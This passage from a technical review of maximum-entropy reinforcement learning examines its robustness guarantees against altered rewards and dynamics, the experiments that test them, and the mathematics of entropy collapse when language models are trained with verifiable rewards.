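Other policies do worse against the same adversary:

| Policy | Expected training reward | Lowest expected reward in the robust set |
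|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 73% first arm, 27% second | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Even choice | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If the policy always takes the first arm, the adversary can cut that arm's reward by almost log 2, or 0.69, if it also raises the unused arm's reward far enough. Compared with that policy, the mixed policy earns 0.27 less under the training reward but 0.31 more in the worst case.

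With α = 0.1, the policy takes the first arm 99.995% of the time, and its guaranteed value rises to 1.93. The value is higher because the guarantee now covers only a much weaker adversary, which can take only about 0.07 from the first arm. Even a policy that always chose that arm would earn at least 1.93 against this adversary.

### Theorem 4.1 and its test

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended their earlier result on rewards and used it as a step towards a result on changed dynamics. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes a finite reward and a policy that gives every action some probability. With α = 1, it equates the MaxEnt objective with the worst-case return over all rewards r′ that satisfy

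E[ Σ log ∫ exp( r(s,a) − r′(s,a) ) da ] ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, the expectation is over the states that the policy visits, and ε is the adversary's budget. Because the limit applies to the average over visited states, the adversary can make a large change in one state and smaller changes elsewhere. The set therefore depends on the policy. The two sides match exactly when the budget is zero, and a larger budget lowers the guaranteed return by the same amount.

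Eysenbach and Levine tested the theorem on four continuous-control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments, using five random seeds. They compared soft actor-critic with SVG-0, which learns a stochastic policy without an entropy term, and with fictitious play, which here trains on an adversarially chosen reward at every update. Soft actor-critic and SVG-0 both did well on the ordinary reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward.

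The test used the adversary defined in the theorem, whose reward is r(s,a) − log π(a|s). The worst-case score is therefore the ordinary return plus entropy, the kind of objective that soft actor-critic is built to maximise. A policy trained without an entropy term is not optimised for this score. The experiment confirms that the algorithm can optimise the theorem's objective, but it does not test a mistake that a designer might make, such as leaving out a penalty or rewarding the wrong event.

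In an experiment on ten five-armed bandits in Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper, MaxEnt RL reached the best possible worst-case reward, while fictitious play failed unless it could also see the rewards of arms it had not chosen. This result has the same limitation, because the adversary again picked its rewards from the theorem's set.

### When the training reward is outside its own robust set

Theorem 4.1 uses plain entropy, so its constraint has no reference policy. For a single decision with a finite number of actions and a budget of zero, the constraint is

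Σ exp( (r(a) − r′(a)) / α ) ≤ 1

If the reward does not change, every term equals 1 and the sum is the number of actions, so the training reward is outside the set when there are two or more actions.

In the bandit, whose arms pay 2 and 1 in training, the entropy-regularised value with α = 1 is log(e² + e), or 2.31. The theorem guarantees at least that much for every reward function in the set. No policy can earn 2.31 from the training reward, so the guarantee holds only because the set excludes it. The "worst-case" reward function in the set pays 2.31 on both arms, more than either arm pays in training.

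Eysenbach and Levine acknowledged that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. In an appendix, they reported the "somewhat surprising" result that raising the temperature shrinks the robust set, which would mean that more entropy gives less robustness.

Brekelmans and colleagues traced both oddities to a missing constant, log n, by which the entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Subtracting α log n from the objective lowers the guaranteed value in the bandit from 2.31 to 1.62 and enlarges the set. An unchanged reward now gives a sum of exactly 1, so the set includes the training reward. The corrected set also grows with α, as expected.

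The correction leaves the policy unchanged, but the theorem now guarantees a lower return over a larger set of rewards. Only the corrected version is much use to a designer whose training reward may be slightly wrong, because its set includes rewards on every side of the training reward, with some actions made worse and others better.

### Training on a wrong reward

Husain and colleagues tested a case closer to the practical problem by training soft actor-critic on an altered reward and measuring its performance on the true one. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a rod upright, they added a random bonus of about 5 wherever the true reward was −5 or lower. This made poor positions look better than they were, although the upright position still had the highest reward. In HalfCheetah, they added about 3 wherever the true reward was zero or negative.

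In both tasks, some entropy improved performance on the true reward, but too much hurt it, at a coefficient of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah. These results are better evidence than a test against the theorem's own adversary, because the researchers chose the reward alterations separately from it.

It is still hard to credit the improvement to the guarantee. The true reward was lower than the training reward in the altered states and equal to it elsewhere. Because no increases compensated for these decreases, the true reward lies outside the corrected robust set for every α. The entropy term may have helped by improving exploration, which can raise performance even when the reward is correct. The experiment didn't include matching runs on the unaltered reward, so it cannot separate the effect of better exploration from that of robustness to a wrong reward.

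### An uncertain goal

Eysenbach and Levine (2019) also interpreted MaxEnt RL without an adversary. In their interpretation, an agent has a belief about which behaviour will solve a task, but does not know which one is right. It makes one attempt per episode until it succeeds, and its regret is the expected number of attempts.

If the policy produces the right behaviour with probability π, the expected number of attempts is 1/π. The policy that minimises the average of this number over the agent's belief p is proportional to the square root of p. MaxEnt RL with α = 1 produces the same policy if the reward for each behaviour is ½ log p.

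Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and the right jar with probability 0.2. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the policy looks left two thirds of the time. It takes 1.8 attempts on average to find the cookie (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3), compared with 2 for a policy that chooses evenly. A policy that always looked left would never finish if the cookie were on the right, so its expected number of attempts is infinite.

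On ten randomly generated five-armed bandits, MaxEnt RL with this reward converged to the lowest possible regret. This result gives a clear reason for randomness, but the reward has to encode the agent's belief about the goal in a particular way, and an ordinary task reward usually does not. For tasks with several steps, Eysenbach and Levine proved that a suitable reward exists if some policy can produce the required distribution of behaviour, but their general proof does not show how to find that reward. The policy also has no memory of failed attempts. An agent that remembered looking in the left jar would try the right one next and need only 1.2 attempts on average, with no randomness.

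### Which mistakes the guarantee omits

Within the robust set, the reward for one action can fall only if the reward for another rises. By Jensen's inequality, every r′ in the set has an average under the reference policy at least as high as that of r. In the bandit with α = 1, the first arm's reward can fall by 0.5 only if the second arm's reward rises by at least 1.05.

But a designer can easily overrate one action without underrating another. Suppose the first arm is actually worth 1.5, while the second is worth 1, as the designer specified. The mixed policy earns 1.37, which is below its guaranteed 1.62, while a policy that always takes the first arm earns 1.5. If the first arm is instead worth nothing, the mixed policy earns 0.27 and the deterministic one earns zero. The guarantee covers neither case, but randomness helps in the second because the designer's error reversed the order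 of the arms.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gave a more general formula that includes both the temperature and the adversary's budget. A positive budget ε lets the adversary lower rewards without raising any, and it reduces the guaranteed value by ε. The budget must be about 0.28 to cover the bandit with true rewards of 1.5 and 1, which reduces the guarantee to 1.34. This bound is valid, but part of it is trivial, because lowering every reward by ε lowers any policy's return per step by ε, with or without entropy.

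That paper is mainly about the entropy of the states an agent visits, which also corresponds exactly to a set of altered rewards. The worst-case reward change depends on how often the policy visits each state, whereas under policy entropy it depends only on the action probabilities within a state. Ashlag and colleagues conclude that policy entropy mainly protects against local changes, and state entropy against changes that exploit the agent's overall pattern of movement. They also prove that entropy regularisation has no such exact equivalence for changed dynamics.

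The amount of protection also depends on α. With a uniform reference over n actions and no extra budget, the adversary can only cut an action's reward by less than α log n. Schulman and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari, where even the full set of 18 joystick commands would allow a cut of less than 0.03 per step. As α approaches zero, the adversary is limited to rewards that are nowhere lower than the training reward, and any policy would earn at least its training return under them.

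Raising α widens the robust set but lowers performance. At α = 3, the bandit's set is large enough to include a cut of 2 to the first arm's reward, but only if the second arm's reward rises by at least 8.9. At that α, the policy takes the better arm just 58% of the time.

The guarantee also applies only to the policy that is executed, and a robot trained with soft actor-critic often takes the mean action instead of sampling. For continuous actions, this deterministic policy has an infinite divergence from a uniform reference, so the lower bound on its return is minus infinity. The robot may still cope well with a changed reward, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

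A further omission is any connection to what the designer is actually unsure about. The set depends on α and the reference policy, so it treats a carefully measured reward and a guess alike. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) deals with this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model learns the reward from people's preferences. It introduces a separate adversary that alters the estimated distribution of each response's reward, at a cost. With λ for the weight of that cost, the worst-case reward is

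−λ log E[ exp(−r/λ) ]

When λ = 1, a response whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 has a mean reward of 1 but a worst-case reward of about 0.57. A response with a guaranteed reward of 1 has a worst-case reward of 1. The adversary's weight λ need not equal the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related objection to relying on the KL penalty, calling it a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward by limiting how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximises that reward within the limit. The paper argues for correcting the reward signal directly.

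Designers can also choose a training reward to protect against particular mistakes. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine listed possible rewards and searched for a training reward whose robust set contained them all. They tested this on ten five-armed bandits, each with five candidate rewards. MaxEnt RL on the resulting reward reached 91% of the best possible worst-case score, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly among the arms and 56% for a policy trained on the lowest candidate reward for each arm. The method requires the full candidate rewards in advance, so it protects against an unforeseen mistake only if the true reward also falls inside the robust set.

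## Is it robust when the environment changes?

A robot trained in simulation may encounter a heavier load or a misplaced object once deployed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual view that entropy improves robustness because the policy continues to choose among several good actions, while a deterministic policy can be brittle. Part of this claim has been proved, but the proof requires training on a different reward from the one the designer cares about. Simulated experiments support a somewhat broader claim, provided the entropy coefficient is large enough. Neither the proof nor the experiments support the broadest claim, that any policy trained with an entropy term can handle whatever change it encounters.

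### Theorem 4.2 and the pessimistic reward

Theorem 4.2 in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper concerns an adversary that alters the dynamics, meaning the probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state s′. With p̃ for the altered dynamics and T for the number of steps in an episode, the theorem states

min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T )

where J is the MaxEnt objective with α = 1 and the minimum is over a robust set of altered dynamics. The left side is the policy's score in the worst of these environments. The right side depends only on the training environment, so an agent can raise this lower bound without ever meeting the adversary.

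The two sides use different rewards, however. The designer cares about r, but the agent has to train on a pessimistic reward:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H[s′|s,a]

The logarithm makes the agent averse to risk. A policy that receives a reward of 1 on half of its steps and 9 on the other half averages 5 per step, but its average log reward equals that of a steady 3, so the agent would prefer a steady 4 to this policy. The second term is the entropy of the next state, which rewards the policy for visiting states where the outcome is already uncertain and the adversary has less to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can drop it. Otherwise, computing it requires a model of the dynamics.

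The factor 1/T gives entropy a very large weight, because the reward terms add up to only the average log reward over an episode, while the policy's entropy counts in full at every step. In a 100-step episode, this is equivalent to training on log r with a temperature of 100. An action that doubled the reward on all 100 steps would be only about twice as likely as the alternative.

The theorem also assumes that every reward is positive, so that its logarithm exists, and that the next-state entropy is finite. A deterministic physics simulator with continuous states fails the second condition, because its next-state entropy is minus infinity.

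The proof turns a change in the dynamics into a change in the reward. It takes the logarithm of the return in the altered environment, reweights the training episodes by p̃/p, and applies Jensen's inequality twice. This leaves the average of (1/T) log r, minus (log p − log p̃) at every step. The subtracted term acts like a reduction in the reward, so the duality used to prove Theorem 4.1, the result for altered rewards, applies again.

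### Which changes are in the robust set?

The robust set contains the dynamics for which the following divergence, averaged over training episodes, is at most the adversary's budget ε:

d(p, p̃) = Σ log ∬ p(s′|s,a) / p̃(s′|s,a) da ds′

The sum runs over the steps of the episode. The measure is unusual because it adds the ratios for all actions and next states without weighting them by their probability. Suppose a state has only one action, which leads to either of two next states with probability 0.5. If the dynamics don't change, the term for this state is log 2, or 0.69. Changing the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95 gives ratios of 10 and 0.53, and the term becomes log 10.53, or 2.35.

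If a change makes a formerly possible transition impossible, the ratio is infinite, so a solid wall across the policy's usual route is outside the set for any finite budget. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that robust control normally uses different sets, such as those defined by a limit on the KL divergence, and that MaxEnt RL may not be robust over them.

Their Lemma 4.3 gives the size of the budget when actions are discrete:

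ε = T · E[ H_p̃[s′|s,a] + H_π[a|s] ] ≥ T · E[ H_π[a|s] ]

The first entropy is that of the next state under the adversary's dynamics, and the second is the policy's. The budget is therefore at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, provided the next-state entropy is non-negative. A designer who wants a larger robust set can raise the entropy coefficient. Even if this bound held for continuous actions, it would be of little use for soft actor-critic with its default entropy target, under which the policy's entropy is negative.

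A simple example shows that the published bound is missing a term. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a reward of 1, and the policy chooses evenly between two actions in a deterministic environment. The return is 10 whatever the dynamics, or about 17 with the policy's entropy included. The pessimistic reward is zero, so the MaxEnt objective is 10 log 2, and the formula gives a lower bound of exp(10 log 2 + log 10) = 10,240 on the return.

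The error arises where the proof replaces the adversary's limit with a penalty. The two problems have the same worst-case dynamics, but their values differ by ε. Ashlag and colleagues include the missing −ε in their own bounds. Here, with a budget of 10 log 2, restoring it lowers the guarantee to exactly 10.

Subtracting ε doesn't change which policy is best when the budget is fixed in advance, so MaxEnt RL on the pessimistic reward still maximises a lower bound on worst-case performance. However, the bound is much weaker than the published formula implies. The budget is at least as large as the entropy the policy adds to the objective (Lemma 4.3), so more entropy extends the guarantee to more environments without raising the guaranteed return.

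### A linear-Gaussian example

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the set with a state and an action that are both numbers from −10 to 10. The next state is As + Ba plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary adds a constant β to the next state and increases the standard deviation to √2. The change is in the robust set if

½β² + c ≤ ε/T

The paper gives the constant c as log(8√π) + log 20, or about 5.65, but evaluating the integral gives about 4.61. With c at 4.61, a budget of 6.61 nats per step allows a shift of up to 2. The allowed shift grows with the square root of the budget that remains after subtracting c. A policy's entropy over this range of actions is at most log 20, or about 3.00 nats, so entropy alone is too small to reach even c.

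The adversary also has to add noise. Eysenbach and Levine note that shifting the next state while keeping the original variance would have an infinite cost. In this example, the theorem therefore does not cover a steady push such as a constant wind, which is one of the most natural changes to worry about.

### Moved holes, displaced pucks and new obstacles

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than the theorem, but they don't test it directly, because the agents trained on ordinary task rewards and several of the environment changes, such as new obstacles, are outside the robust set. Most of the experiments compared soft actor-critic with either a version that had almost no entropy term or a standard algorithm that had none.

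In one task, a simulated robot arm learned to insert a peg into a hole, using either standard or MaxEnt RL. After training, a search algorithm looked for the hole position that was worst for each policy. When the hole could move only slightly, both methods succeeded almost every time. When it could move up to 1.5 or 2 cm, only the MaxEnt policy still solved the task, and at larger distances neither policy did. The standard policy always took the same route to the hole, while the MaxEnt policy used many.

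In the pushing task, the arm had to move a puck to a goal. In one test, Eysenbach and Levine placed a row of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, between the puck and the goal. The standard policy almost always hit the blocks, while the MaxEnt policy often went around them. Here both policies came from the same code, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for the MaxEnt policy and 0.00001 for the standard one, so entropy probably caused the difference.

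Another test displaced the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. Every policy did well without the disturbance, but only the one trained with the largest entropy coefficient still did well after large displacements. This fits the lemma's prediction that more entropy protects against more changes, though the experiment compared only a few coefficients on a single task.

The required size of the coefficient is hard to predict because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The MaxEnt policy used a coefficient of 0.01 in the obstacle test, but 10 in a task where the arm had to press a button that appeared to have moved.

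### Is entropy the same as adding noise?

A designer could also make a standard policy random by adding noise to its actions. Eysenbach and Levine tested this in a two-dimensional navigation task. The agent started near the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, with a large penalty for entering certain regions near the start. After training, they added an L-shaped obstacle further along.

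The MaxEnt policy had low entropy in the first half of the episode, where a random step could reduce the reward, and higher entropy in the second half. It often got around the new obstacle, while the standard policy always hit it. With Gaussian noise added, the standard policy could get past the obstacle, but it also strayed into the low-reward regions. The MaxEnt policy did better because it had learned where it could act randomly without losing much reward.

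This explanation applies only if the robot samples its actions from the learned policy. If it always takes the mean action, it loses the variety of routes that got it past the blocks.

Entropy regularisation may also make the agent's most likely path more robust. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies tasks where the agent must never enter certain failure states. Suppose an agent on a grid has four moves, but next to a cliff one of them leads over the edge. A safe policy there can have an entropy of at most log 3, compared with log 4 elsewhere, so the entropy bonus for each step beside the cliff is at least 0.29α below the maximum available elsewhere, where α is the temperature. In the paper's experiments, raising the temperature moved the most likely path further from the edge. This path took longer to reach the target but withstood stronger noise in the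 agent's actions than the agent had met in training.

Massiani and colleagues proved that when the penalty for failure exceeds a finite threshold, the agent's most likely actions match those under an absolute ban on failure. They demonstrated robustness only by experiment, and they measured whether the agent stayed safe, whereas Eysenbach and Levine studied its return. The same preference for states with many acceptable actions made soft actor-critic fail on precision tasks such as flying a drone, so it may also hurt an agent that needs to pass through a narrow gap.

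### Noise in what the agent observes

An environment can also differ from training because the sensors are worse. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) tested this on two chaotic systems: the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. In both, the agent's task was to keep a penalty on the system's behaviour low.

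One study trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy levels, including zero, with perfect observations. It then added three levels of Gaussian noise to their observations and measured the proportional increase in cost. For example, if the noise raised the cost from 100 to 130, the increase was 0.3.

Some entropy regularisation made the policies more robust in both systems. In the Lorenz system, robustness kept improving as the entropy coefficient rose. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it improved up to a threshold and then got worse, most clearly at the highest coefficient. Raising the coefficient therefore does not reliably increase robustness, even within one algorithm and one kind of disturbance.

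Theorem 4.2 cannot explain these results. It assumes that the agent sees the true state, and in these experiments the entropy coefficient fell to zero after the first quarter of training. All the policies then trained on the ordinary objective, so the early entropy must have worked by changing the solution that training reached. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that temporary entropy can help training escape a poor solution.

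Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for a sign of this in the networks' weights. They multiplied together the norms of each layer's weight matrix, which gives a limit on how much a network's output can change in response to a small change in its input. As entropy rose, this product fell in the Lorenz system. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system it fell and then rose again, as the sensitivity to noise did. The match suggests that moderate entropy led to smoother policies, but it is only a correlation, since the researchers did not alter the weights separately to test the explanation.

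### Comparisons with methods designed for robustness

Eysenbach and Levine compared MaxEnt RL with two methods built for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, by changing the masses of simulated robots after training. Both methods train the agent against a second player that perturbs its actions. Over five random seeds, MaxEnt RL with a large entropy coefficient was competitive with them and sometimes better, and its algorithm is much simpler.

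The competitors were built on DDPG, an older algorithm than soft actor-critic, so the result might reflect the underlying algorithm instead of the entropy term. Eysenbach and Levine tried to rule this out by giving the competitors larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, but with larger networks PR-MDP became the best method on Hopper when the robot was much heavier.

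More recent work has found larger advantages for methods that target robustness directly. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, kept the entropy term of soft actor-critic and added an adversary that could alter the probabilities of the next state within a KL limit δ. In the critic's target, they replaced the expected value of the next state, V(s′), with its worst-case value:

max over β of { −β log E[ exp(−V(s′)/β) ] − βδ }

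Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0, so its expected value is 9. An adversary limited to 0.1 nats can raise the probability of the bad state from 10% to about 26%, which lowers the expected value to about 7.4. Training on this worst-case value, which is not part of training with an entropy bonus, teaches the agent to avoid actions whose value depends heavily on the assumed dynamics being accurate.

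Across five continuous-control tasks with common perturbations, DR-SAC earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of plain soft actor-critic. Both algorithms learned from a fixed dataset, a setting for which soft actor-critic was not designed. Still, both had an entropy term, so entropy alone left much room to improve robustness.

Soft actor-critic has also shown weaknesses when mass changes. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) compares it with TERL, a method intended to make a robot's behaviour more predictable. Averaged over six tasks, TERL kept a larger share of its original reward than soft actor-critic at all four altered masses.

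The most common alternative in robotics is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as mass, friction and sensor delay during training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that this can help when the real robot's properties fall within or near the training range, but does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions. Too wide a range can make the policy overly cautious.

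In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared soft actor-critic with PPO and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. They trained each algorithm on 18 simulated tasks with five levels of randomisation, from none to very wide, and tested it in environments with altered mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. No algorithm had a consistent advantage. Randomisation substantially improved soft actor-critic on two walking-robot tasks, so its entropy term was not an adequate substitute for randomisation on those tasks.

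The two widest randomisation ranges used in training did not consistently beat narrower ones either, even though they included all of the more severely altered test environments. Hamed and colleagues did not vary the entropy coefficient, and they tested only the best training run for each setting. Their results therefore count against a large general advantage for soft actor-critic but cannot isolate the effect of entropy.

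### Where the popular claim has no support

No theorem or experiment described here shows that soft actor-critic, with its usual reward and automatically tuned temperature, will withstand an arbitrary change. A stronger theorem of the same kind is also unlikely to show this. Ashlag and colleagues proved that entropy regularisation has no exact equivalent for altered dynamics, and their proof applies to any regulariser that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics. The proof uses a constant reward, which means the dynamics cannot affect the return, so the regulariser would have to be zero for every policy. An exact method therefore has to take the reward into account.

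Their experiments also show that the benefit depends on the kind of change. They trained agents to cross an empty eight-by-eight grid, using the largest entropy coefficients that reduced normal performance by less than 5%. When they scattered small obstacles over the grid, the agent with policy entropy alone succeeded much more often than one with no regularisation, and slightly more often than one also rewarded for visiting a wide range of states. When a large wall blocked part of the grid, the agent with the state reward did much better than the one with policy entropy alone. Random actions along one main route can get an agent around a small obstacle, but a large wall may require a different route.

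Entropy regularisation can even increase the risk of disaster in an unchanged environment. Ashlag and colleagues proved that, at any temperature, there are tasks where it lowers the average return in the worst few percent of episodes by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, suppose one action always returns 10, while another returns about 20 in 99 episodes out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the other, for an average of 9.99. An ordinary optimal policy always takes the safe action. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy takes the risky one almost half the time and loses 1,000 in about one episode in 200.

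## Why does entropy collapse when language models are trained to reason?

A language model begins reinforcement learning with a policy that already strongly favours some tokens over others, because it has been trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, whereas a simulated robot usually begins with a nearly random policy. RLVR concentrates the model's probabilities further. Token-level entropy often falls close to zero early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse, and accuracy tends to stop rising at around the same time. Many researchers therefore suspect that the models stop improving because they have stopped exploring. The fall in entropy has a fairly simple mathematical explanation, but the evidence that it causes the plateau is mixed.

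### Entropy and accuracy over 2,400 steps

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurements, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, related algorithms that estimate advantages in different ways. They set the KL penalty to zero and added no entropy bonus.

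In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero. Averaged over runs with the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in validation accuracy. The first 800 steps, a third of training, accounted for 94% of the drop in entropy and 93% of the gain in accuracy.

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the relationship between the two quantities:

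R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is validation accuracy, H is token-level entropy on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Accuracy therefore rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among, falls towards one. When exp(H) reaches one, H is zero and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

Suppose a model scores 20% when its entropy is 0.6 nats and 45% when its entropy has fallen to 0.1. Then a is about 35 percentage points, b is about 84, and the ceiling, reached at zero entropy, is about 49%. According to the formula, the model can therefore improve by less than four more points.

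Cui and colleagues fitted a and b using only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, then predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For the final step, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 points. Training the same model with GRPO, RLOO or PRIME gave the same curve. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so a researcher could estimate them for a large model from smaller ones in its family.

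Cui and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the policy gains reward by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left. They warned that the relationship may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different entropy patterns with different starting models or with training data from another policy. The formula applies only to runs without any intervention to control entropy.

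A close fit between entropy and accuracy is also limited evidence that models gain accuracy by giving up entropy. Both change quickly at first and then level off, so they would lie near a smooth curve even if neither caused the other. For example, both could change because the model becomes surer of answers it has learned are right.

### Why an update lowers entropy

A language model computes a score, or logit, z(a) for each possible next token a. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

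p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Raising one logit slightly changes the entropy of this distribution at the rate

∂H/∂z(a) = −p(a) [ log p(a) + H ]

If an update changes each logit by Δz(a), the total change in entropy is, to first order,

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a) [ log p(a) + H ] Δz(a) = −Cov( log p(a), Δz(a) )

The second step works because the average of log p(a) under the policy is −H. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from earlier work by Liu. They concluded that entropy falls when the logits that rise tend to belong to tokens that were already likely.

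The algorithm determines how far each logit moves. Under natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy, the change is Δz(a) = ηA(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the token's advantage. The change in entropy is then

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log p(a), A(a) )

Ordinary policy gradient changes a token's logit by ηp(a)A(a), the product of the learning rate, the token's probability and its advantage, so the logits of likely tokens change more than those of rare tokens with the same advantage.

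### An example with three tokens

Suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.61 nats. If only the most likely token leads to a correct answer, it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average reward is then 0.80, so the most likely token has an advantage of +0.20 and the other two have advantages of −0.80.

With a reward on a single token, the covariance simplifies to p(log p + H) for that token. For the common one this is 0.80 × (−0.22 + 0.61), or about 0.31, so entropy changes by −0.31η. For the rarest token it is 0.05 × (−3.00 + 0.61), or about −0.12, so entropy rises by 0.12η. The same calculation for each token, under both kinds of gradient, gives:

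| Rewarded token | Change in entropy, natural gradient | Change in entropy, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.80 | −0.31η | −0.08η |
| Probability 0.15 | +0.19η | +0.06η |
| Probability 0.05 | +0.12η | +0.02η |

The approximation is accurate for small steps. In an exact natural-gradient calculation with η = 0.1, entropy falls from 0.613 to 0.582 nats if the common token is correct and rises to 0.625 nats if the rarest token is correct.

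Each column adds up to zero, so entropy would not change on average if each of the three tokens were right a third of the time. Entropy falls because the tokens a competent model gives the highest probability are right more often than that. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, so that each token was right exactly as often as the model chose it, the average change in entropy under natural gradient would be about −0.21η.

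Measurements by Cui and colleagues support this account. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single action, and recorded the covariance and the change in entropy. The two followed very similar curves. The covariance was large early in training, then shrank but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher for easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicted correctness, than for hard ones.

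A few tokens accounted for much of the entropy collapse. In the first training step, the average covariance over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain only a tiny fraction of tokens, all with high covariance.

### What the tabular assumption leaves out

The theorem assumes a tabular softmax policy, in which every combination of text and next token has its own logit and changing one does not affect the others. A language model computes all its logits from shared weights, so an update that makes one token more likely in one proof also changes token probabilities in many other texts, including texts on which the model received no reward. The theorem also treats the distribution of texts as fixed, although training changes what the model writes and therefore which texts the average covers.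 It is a first-order result and ignores ratio clipping.

These omissions can matter a good deal. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin flip. A random reward has no covariance with a token's probability, so the formula predicts no change in entropy. Instead, entropy fell steadily with ratio clipping and rose without it.

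Chen and colleagues traced the discrepancy to clipping and to higher-order terms in the learning rate. They calculated that, without clipping, random rewards for a choice between two options lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and raise it if the probability is higher. The noise tends to make a fairly even policy less even, while a very uneven policy has more room to become even.

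In a similar test, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave several algorithms a choice between two arms with the same average reward. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever arm the starting policy was more likely to choose. Part of the collapse may therefore come from details of the algorithm rather than from the rewards. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy as they train.

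The training recipe also affects how fast entropy falls. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied how many times the algorithm updated the model on each batch of responses. Entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch and at 0.018 nats with four. Smaller and less varied sets of training problems also generally led to lower entropy.

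### Entropy polarity

The covariance is an average over all the tokens the policy might choose, but training works on the tokens it actually sampled. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, worked out the effect of a single sampled token y with advantage A. An ordinary policy-gradient step adds ηA(1 − p(y)) to that token's logit and subtracts ηAp(v) from the logit of every other token v. The resulting change in entropy is

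ΔH ≈ ηA [ −p(y)(log p(y) + H) + Σ p(v)² (log p(v) + H) ]

Zhang and colleagues call the product of A and the bracket the update's entropy polarity. The first term is negative if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and positive if it is below. The second term is the same for every token in that context and is never negative. Rewarding a token therefore lowers entropy only if that token is likely enough for the first term to outweigh the second.

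In the three-token example, exp(−H) is 0.54 and the second term is 0.21. The bracket is −0.10 for the common token, +0.41 for the middle one and +0.33 for the rarest. A single reward for the rarest token therefore raises entropy more than a single reward for the common token lowers it. But the model samples the common token 16 times as often as the rarest. Multiplying each value by its token's probability gives −0.08, +0.06 and +0.02, which match the ordinary-gradient column above.

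This imbalance explains why collapse is easier to start than to reverse. An unlikely token can raise entropy only if the model samples it and the response has a positive advantage, and the model samples such tokens less often as the distribution narrows. When the advantage is negative, the effect on entropy reverses, so penalising a common token raises entropy.

The polarity closely matched the entropy changes that Zhang and colleagues measured during training, and a small fraction of updates again accounted for a large share of the total change. The tokens whose updates raised entropy the most were often connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", which leave many continuations open. Those whose updates lowered it the most included "find", "values" and "final". The derivation still treats the logits in each context as independent, so it does not capture the effects of shared weights.

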